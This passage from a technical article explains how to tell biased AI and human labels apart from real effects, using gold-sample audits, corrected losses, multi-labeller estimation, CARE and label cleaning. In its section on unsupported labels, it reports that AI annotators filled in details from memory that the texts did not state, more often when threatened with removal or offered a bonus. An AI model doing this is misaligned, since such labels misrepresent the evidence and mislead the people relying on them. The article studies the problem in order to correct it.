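The argument doesn't work when all the controls share the ambiguity. In the running example, a researcher could repeat the analysis with another 1,000 answers from the same labeller, a different decorrelation method or a larger detector. Each result would be the same under both readings, because the readings imply the same combinations of text, length and recorded label. Agreement among a hundred such controls would therefore provide no more evidence for one reading than the first control did.

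The controls in the bias-head audit had this weakness. They used two models and several versions of the prompt, but in all of them the unfair responses were mostly short and the fair ones mostly long. Before running the four-prompt experiment, Alam predicted that the head score would follow length and have almost no correlation with the label. The prediction about the label was wrong. Alam concludes that correlational checks can show that a measure is confounded, but never with what.

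Agreement between separate groups of annotators is better evidence, though it has a similar limit. Weon and Kang used one SQuAD annotator's labels to choose the examples on which surface features were misleading, then used other annotators' labels to measure the effect of removing those features. AUROC rose by 0.155, compared with 0.176 when they used the first annotator's labels throughout, so the result didn't depend on reusing the same labels. But the annotators had done the same task and agreed 97.3% of the time, so a habit they shared would have affected both figures.

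Some controls rule out a particular explanation. Weon and Kang tested whether the gains on their selected examples would appear on any predictor's mistakes. They made artificial predictors that were as accurate as the surface-based one but whose mistakes were unrelated to surface features. On the examples these predictors got wrong, removing the features lowered AUROC by about as much as it did overall. The gains therefore weren't a general effect of selecting a predictor's mistakes, but the control couldn't show that the surface features were irrelevant to the true label.

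More measurements of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity, because the two readings disagree only about the 150 long type B answers that the dataset records as correct. A control can distinguish the readings only if it adds new information about those answers, for example from a more careful check of a few of them. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues' theorem on reward bias substitution shows that audit data alone can't predict the effect of further training.

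## What extra information can separate a bad label from a real effect?

The two readings of the running example differ only on 150 long answers that the dataset records as correct. The most direct way to find out which is right is to check some of the labels more carefully than the labeller did.

### Checking a sample by hand

Suppose the 1,000 answers represent a much larger dataset with the same proportions. A developer picks 200 random long answers recorded as correct and asks experts to judge them. If the labeller made the 150 mistakes, 37.5% of long answers recorded as correct are wrong. The experts should then find about 75 wrong answers in the sample, which gives an error rate with a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. They should find no wrong answers among 200 short answers recorded as correct, which would put the error rate for that group below about 1.5%.

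If every recorded label is right, the experts will find no mistakes at either length. Far fewer checks are enough to tell this case from the other extreme. If 37.5% of the labels were wrong, ten random checks would find no mistakes only about 1% of the time.

A small audit can also show whether decorrelation is worthwhile. In the running example, decorrelation improves true accuracy if more than 25 of the 150 disputed labels are wrong. Those 25 labels are about 6% of the long answers recorded as correct. An audit of 40 such answers would find about 15 wrong labels, or 38%, and even the low end of the margin of error, 22%, is well above 6%.

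The 37.5% isn't yet the labeller's error rate, which is the share of wrong long answers that it accepts. To calculate that, the experts must also check some long answers recorded as wrong. Let *r* be the share of long answers recorded as correct, *m* the share of those that are really wrong, and *v* the share of the rejected ones that are really wrong. The error rate is then

*a* = *rm* / [*rm* + (1 − *r*)*v*]

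Here *r* is 0.8, *m* is 0.375 and *v* is 1, so *a* is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The margin on *m* alone puts *a* between 55% and 64%.

The audit should be blind, so the experts shouldn't see the recorded labels or know that the developer suspects the long answers. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends sampling separately from any subgroups that matter and keeping the gold labels out of prompts and training data. It also describes a cheaper option in which a strong language model labels the sample and people check its labels. But seeing the model's labels first could lead them to repeat its mistakes.

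An audit can reveal only the patterns the developer looks for. In the earlier variation where the labeller accepted every fluent wrong answer, an audit by length alone would still give an error rate of 60%. Separating fluent from clumsy answers would give 100% for the fluent ones and 20% for the clumsy ones.

### Correcting the loss for known error rates

A developer who knows the labeller's error rates can change the training loss so that the mistakes cancel on average. Wang and colleagues propose this after showing that fairness constraints can harm a well-labelled group. Let ℓ₊ be the detector's loss on an answer if the right label is "correct", and ℓ₋ its loss if the right label is "wrong". For answers of a given length, let *a* be the chance that the labeller accepts a wrong answer and *b* the chance that it rejects a correct one.

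The aim is to find a loss *U* for answers recorded as correct and a loss *V* for answers recorded as wrong that average out to the true loss:

(1 − *b*)*U* + *bV* = ℓ₊ for truly correct answers

*aU* + (1 − *a*)*V* = ℓ₋ for truly wrong answers

Solving the two equations gives

*U* = [(1 − *a*)ℓ₊ − *b*ℓ₋] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

*V* = [(1 − *b*)ℓ₋ − *a*ℓ₊] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For long answers in the running example, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0, so *U* is ℓ₊ and *V* is 2.5ℓ₋ − 1.5ℓ₊. The 150 wrong long answers that the labeller accepted contribute 150ℓ₊, and the 100 that it rejected contribute 250ℓ₋ − 150ℓ₊. The sum is 250ℓ₋, which is what 250 correct labels would have given. The detector's estimate for wrong long answers therefore falls from 60% to 0%, whereas equal group weights only reduced it to 27%. The correction doesn't require equal acceptance rates, so it preserves any real link between length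 and correctness.

Wang and colleagues point out that the same loss can be used to choose between models on a validation set with biased labels. They report that their corrections improved both accuracy and fairness in experiments. They also correct the fairness constraints, but this correction, unlike the corrected loss, assumes that a prediction adds no information about the true label once the recorded label is known. In the running example, their formula gives the perfect detector a true-positive rate of 62.5% on long answers, when the real rate is 100%.

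The correction needs good estimates of the error rates. If a developer used 55% instead of 60%, the detector's estimate for wrong long answers would be about 11%. If they used 64%, the total would contain a negative multiple of ℓ₊. With the usual logarithmic loss, the total could then fall without limit as the detector's estimate approached zero. The correction also becomes unstable as *a* + *b* approaches 1, because it divides by a number close to zero.

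A second method from the same paper needs only the sum *a* + *b* for each group. It takes the detector's loss on the recorded labels, subtracts its loss after the labels are shuffled within the group, and divides the difference by 1 − *a* − *b*. In its simplest form, the method assumes that half of each group is truly correct. On long answers, the perfect detector disagrees with 30% of the recorded labels and 50% of the shuffled ones, so its score is (0.3 − 0.5)/0.4, or −0.5. A detector that accepts every long answer disagrees with 20% in both cases and scores 0. Lower is better, so this method also selects the perfect detector.

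Both methods assume that errors depend only on length and the true label. If the labeller accepts all fluent wrong answers, none of them has a "wrong" label to reweight, so a correction based on the 60% average misses them and overcorrects the clumsy answers.

### Correcting an estimate with a gold sample

Many researchers want to estimate a quantity rather than train a detector, such as how much more often long answers are correct than short ones. They can use a small set of gold labels to remove the bias without assuming anything about what caused the errors.

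Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, explain two widely used versions, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference. Both start with an estimate from cheap labels and then use the gold sample to measure how far off it is. For a simple proportion,

corrected share = average recorded label + average of (true label − recorded label) in the gold sample

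The dataset records 80% of long answers as correct. In a random sample of 200 long answers, experts should find about 60 that the labeller wrongly accepted. The correction is therefore −30 percentage points, which brings the share down to 50%. For short answers the correction is zero, so the gap between long and short disappears. In the linear model from the previous section, we use the gold sample to measure the labeller's tilt τ, then subtract it from β + τ.

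The general formula allows for gold samples in which some answers are more likely to be chosen than others:

*ψ* = *ψ*(predicted label) + (*R*/ρ) × [*ψ*(true label) − *ψ*(predicted label)]

*R* is 1 if the experts checked the answer and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the probability that the answer was chosen for checking. If they check one in five long answers, each error they find in those answers counts five times. The term *ψ* can be an answer's contribution to an average or to the equations that define a regression, so the same method can correct a logistic regression. Researchers can also use the gold labels to train a better predictor, as long as they never use it to predict an answer it was trained on.

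The method requires correct gold labels and known sampling probabilities, but it allows the labeller's mistakes to depend on length, fluency or anything else. It may save few expert judgements when the labeller is poor. With 200 gold labels alone, the margin of error for the share of correct long answers is about 6.9 percentage points. Adding the labeller's verdicts on a very large dataset reduces it only to about 6.4 points. If the labeller had wrongly accepted only 5% of long answers instead of 30%, the margin would be about 3 points.

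Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss the same approach for studies that use language models to simulate human participants. They warn that its gains may be modest when human behaviour varies a lot. They contrast it with the common practice of checking that a model agrees with people in one setting and then treating it as interchangeable with them in another. In the largest test they review, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 studies, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. Good agreement on a sample therefore isn't enough to justify using the uncorrected labels.

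### Comparing three or more imperfect labellers

Gold labels may be too expensive or impossible to get. Egami and Shin show how labels from three or more imperfect labellers can replace them, if the labellers' mistakes are independent in a particular sense.

At least three labellers are needed for the data to provide as many independent facts as there are unknowns. If two labellers accept or reject each answer, the data provide three independent facts about how often each combination of verdicts occurs, but there are five unknowns: the share of answers that are truly correct and two error rates for each labeller. Adding a third labeller raises both counts to seven.

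Suppose two more judges assess the long answers, and each accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The developer doesn't know these rates. Let Δ be a labeller's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its rate for wrong ones, and *p* the share of long answers that are correct. If the labellers' mistakes are independent once the true label is known, the covariance between labellers 1 and 2 is *p*(1 − *p*)Δ₁Δ₂. It follows that

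cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ / cov₂₃ = *p*(1 − *p*)Δ₁²

If the original labeller is number 1, the observed covariances would be 0.07, 0.07 and 0.1225, so the left side is 0.04. The way all three verdicts vary together shows that *p* is one half, so Δ₁ is 0.4. The original labeller accepts 80% of long answers overall, so it must accept 100% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. This recovers the error rate without any gold labels. It needs only one further assumption, that a particular labeller does better than chance, because otherwise "correct" and "wrong" could be swapped.

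This calculation covers only long answers, so it allows all three labellers to favour length. The older theory it builds on allowed no shared source of error. Egami and Shin instead require the labellers to be independent only among examples with the same true label and the same measured features, which can include length, topic and a text embedding. The assumption still fails if the labellers share a weakness that those features don't capture. In the worst case, all three accept the same 150 wrong answers. They then agree on everything, and the method estimates that 80% of long answers are correct and that no labeller made a mistake.

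Measuring the shared weakness doesn't always solve the problem. If the original labeller accepts every long, fluent answer, its verdicts give no information about which of those answers are right. The method would then need three other labellers who can tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

After estimating the error rates, the method replaces each verdict *X* with (*X* − *a*)/Δ, where *a* is again the labeller's acceptance rate for wrong answers. For the original labeller, acceptance becomes 1 and rejection becomes −1.5, which are also the coefficients of ℓ₊ in the corrected loss. The adjusted verdicts average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The method then multiplies them in pairs and triples, and combines the products so that a mistake in one labeller's estimated rates doesn't bias the result.

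Egami and Shin tested this on 1,412 online complaints in China. They estimated how whether a complaint accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing was related to whether local officials reported it to their superiors. Experts had labelled every complaint, which provided a benchmark. The last column gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the benchmark across 500 resamples of the data.

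| Source of the labels | Estimated coefficient | Intervals containing the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all complaints | −1.039 | |
| One language model at a time | −1.869 to −0.388 | 15% to 57% |
| Language models plus 500 gold labels | −1.279 | 98% |
| Three language models, no gold labels | −0.844 | 86% |

Combining three models was much safer than trusting any one of them, though 86% is below the intended 95%. The independence assumption probably held only approximately. When the researchers simulated labels with independent errors for 12,973 political advertisements, the method's intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time. Intervals from a majority vote of the same three labels contained it 1.8% of the time.

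With four or more labellers, some tests of the independence assumption are possible. Four labellers provide 15 facts for a model with only nine unknowns, so the model may fail to fit. But a good fit doesn't prove independence, since four labellers with identical mistakes would fit as perfectly as four with none. Egami and Shin recommend choosing labellers that are likely to err for different reasons, such as models from different families, different prompts, and people who haven't seen the models' labels. Related models can be counted as a single labeller.

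### Modelling what AI judges have in common

A developer may not know what weakness the judges share. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to infer it from the judges' scores. Their model assumes that the scores depend on an answer's true quality and on hidden confounders, such as length or style, that affect several judges at once.

The version for numerical scores begins with the precision matrix Θ, the inverse of the matrix of covariances between judges. An entry of zero means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known. CARE splits this matrix into two parts:

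Θ = *S* − *L*

*S* has few nonzero entries and represents direct links between particular judges. *L* represents a small number of hidden factors that influence many judges, and its eigenvectors show how strongly each factor affects each judge. A penalised fit that favours few direct links and few factors separates *S* from *L*.

The method must then identify which factor is quality, and by default it selects the strongest. If a taste for length explains more of the judges' agreement than quality does, CARE will label length as quality. The paper suggests using a small set of human ratings to choose the factor when this might happen. A second version, for yes-or-no verdicts, sorts the judges into three independent groups and estimates quality and a confounder from how the groups vary together. CARE allows for unmeasured causes of shared errors, whereas Egami and Shin assume that the measured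 features account for all of them. But CARE requires some way of distinguishing quality from those unmeasured causes.

The researchers combined 11 to 20 small language models on 12 benchmarks. On all six benchmarks with numerical scores, CARE came closer to the reference ratings than the alternatives. Its largest reduction in error compared with a majority vote was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback. Compared with the best alternative on each benchmark, CARE reduced error by about 3% to 25%, and by about 8% on UltraFeedback. On five of the other six benchmarks, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method, but the wrong version could be much less accurate. On SHP, a set of human preferences, one version scored 69.5% and the other 54.3%.

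The method estimates quality without true labels, but the researchers chose its settings by performance on a labelled validation set. Most of the reference ratings came from people, who may like some of the same surface features as the judges. In Review-5K, a dataset of conference submissions, one of the factors that CARE had set aside correlated at 0.49 with text length. Length is a plausible confounder, but the correlation can't show whether it deserved some credit, as explained in the previous section.

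### Removing suspicious labels within each group

Decoupled Confident Learning, from Li and colleagues, cleans a dataset using only the recorded labels and a known group for each example. It trains a separate classifier for each group and uses it to predict the recorded labels of examples it hasn't seen. For each group, it then averages the predictions for examples recorded as positive and, separately, for those recorded as negative. It removes an example recorded as positive if its prediction is at or below its group's negative average, and one recorded as negative if its prediction is at or above its group's positive average.

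For long answers in the running example, an ideal classifier predicts 100% for correct answers and 60% for wrong ones. Its predictions average 85% among answers recorded as correct and 60% among those recorded as wrong. The 150 mislabelled answers are exactly at the lower threshold of 60%, so the method removes them all and keeps every accurate label. A real classifier's predictions would vary around 60%, and the method might remove only about half of the mislabelled answers. That would still lower the detector's estimate for wrong long answers from 60% to 43%.

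Using the same thresholds for both lengths would miss all 150 mislabelled answers. Wrong short answers have predictions of zero, which lowers the average prediction for all answers recorded as wrong to 17%, and no mislabelled answer has a prediction that low.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated examples. In the minority group, 40% of the positives had negative labels, and in the majority group, 20% of the negatives had positive labels. The method found more of the wrong labels than a version without separate groups, and a larger share of the labels it removed were wrong. Li and colleagues also report better results than competing approaches on hate speech.

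The cleaning requires almost no extra resources, but it can't distinguish bad labels from a real effect. It uses only information that is the same in both cases, so it would remove the same 150 labels even if they were all correct. It works if errors are random within each group and class. But if the labeller accepts all the fluent wrong answers, the classifier learns to predict "correct" for them too, and the method removes only the 25 clumsy mistakes.

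### Changing the feature and asking for a new label

If the labeller is still available, a researcher can take short answers that it rejected, make them longer without changing what they claim, and ask for new verdicts. Both versions of an answer have the same true label, so if the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong. The researcher can therefore establish that length causes errors without any gold labels, though they may need a few to find out which verdict is wrong.

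In the running example, suppose length alone causes the labeller's mistakes. The labeller would reject 200 wrong short answers but accept about 120 of them after they were lengthened, which again gives a 60% error rate. Lengthening correct answers would not change their labels.

However, an edit can change whether an answer is correct. An added sentence might supply a missing qualification or introduce a false claim. If 20 of the 200 edits made a wrong answer correct, and all 20 of those answers were accepted, the other 100 acceptances would be mistakes. The error rate would be 56%, since 180 answers were still wrong. All 120 acceptances could be right under the second reading, in which long type B answers are often correct because they add a qualification. The experiment would then have measured β + τ again.

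One solution is to make edits and check whether they change the correct label. Weon and Kang, for example, added comments to computer programs and reran the tests. Where no such check exists, experts can judge a sample of the edited pairs. Another option is to add text that has no bearing on the correct label, but obvious padding may not affect a labeller in the way that natural detail does. GPT-4, for example, judged answers unfavourably when Hu and colleagues had repeated their text three times.

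Zhao, Shin and colleagues tested CARE on a dataset of edited answers. Adding emojis or decorative formatting changed CARE's combined score by an average of 0.375 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 0.506 for a simple average of the judges. Adding a fake citation changed CARE's score by 0.233 and the simple average by 0.325. The dataset's creators meant both edits to leave the answers' correctness unchanged, but a fake citation is a false claim, so a lower score might be justified.

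### Labels that are true but unsupported

Editing a name can avoid this problem because the researcher can decide the correct label in advance. Wang and Song (2026) used this method in *When the Text Is Silent* and also found a limit of ordinary audits. They wrote short texts about 995 public figures and gave AI annotators the same texts with each figure's name swapped for one of up to four less famous names. One text said only that the person had joined a community choir. The instructions asked for the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender as stated or implied in the text, so the correct label for each was "cannot determine".

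GPT-5.6 Luna often filled in details missing from a text from memory. Using a famous name instead of an invented one raised its chance of giving the figure's real occupation by 17.0 percentage points, age bracket by 14.9 and country by 6.8. This happened only with figures it recognised. But when a text contradicted the facts about a famous person, none of the three models tested ever chose the remembered label in the main experiment.

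The famous name is a shortcut feature because it predicts the recorded label without being evidence for it. Of the unsupported labels, 98.6% were factually correct about the famous person, so an auditor who checked them against an encyclopedia would approve nearly all of them. Human annotators who recognised the name might make the same mistake. A random sample would also contain few texts that mention a famous person and say little else. Auditors therefore need to check each label against the text and the instructions, and to sample texts where the evidence is missing.

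The wording of the task also affected how often the models made these mistakes. A warning that inaccurate annotators would be removed raised the rate by 8.7 points, and a bonus for giving a specific answer raised it by 12.4. Replacing the name with a placeholder eliminated the mistakes, as did a reminder that the person might only share a name with someone famous. Both remedies had some drawbacks when the models labelled gender.

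### When the experts share the labeller's bias

Gold labels can contain errors too. Suppose the experts in the running example miss half of the labeller's 150 mistakes because they also tend to believe long answers, but judge everything else correctly. The table shows how this affects the three methods that depend on gold labels.

| Quantity for long answers | No checking | Experts find half the mistakes | Experts find every mistake |
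|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of wrong answers that the labeller accepts | 0% | 43% | 60% |
| Detector's estimate for wrong answers, with the corrected loss | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Estimated share of answers that are correct | 80% | 65% | 50% |

Imperfect experts still help here, because they make fewer mistakes than the labeller and in the same direction. The mistakes they find are real, so the audit gives a lower bound on the labeller's error rate. But if the experts share the bias completely, they find no mistakes and the labels look perfect. The confidence intervals won't reveal this, because they account for the size of the gold sample but not for errors in it.

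Biased experts affect the methods without gold labels differently. Egami and Shin suggest treating independent human annotations as another imperfect measurement instead of as the truth. The experts may then have their own error rates and even favour long answers, provided they don't tend to accept the same wrong long answers as the other labellers. CARE could choose the wrong factor if it relied on ratings from people who reward length. Decoupled Confident Learning doesn't use the experts, so their bias can't affect it, but the developer also can't rely on them to check whether the method removed the right labels.

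A developer can test the experts themselves by giving them two versions of an answer that differ only in length, or by planting errors in long and short answers and counting how many they find. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, people caught an estimated 31% of planted errors in long solutions. At that rate, experts checking 200 long answers recorded as correct would find only about 23 of the 75 mistakes. Dividing 23 by 0.31 recovers the total of roughly 75, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the natural ones and that the experts don't tend to miss the same errors as the labeller.
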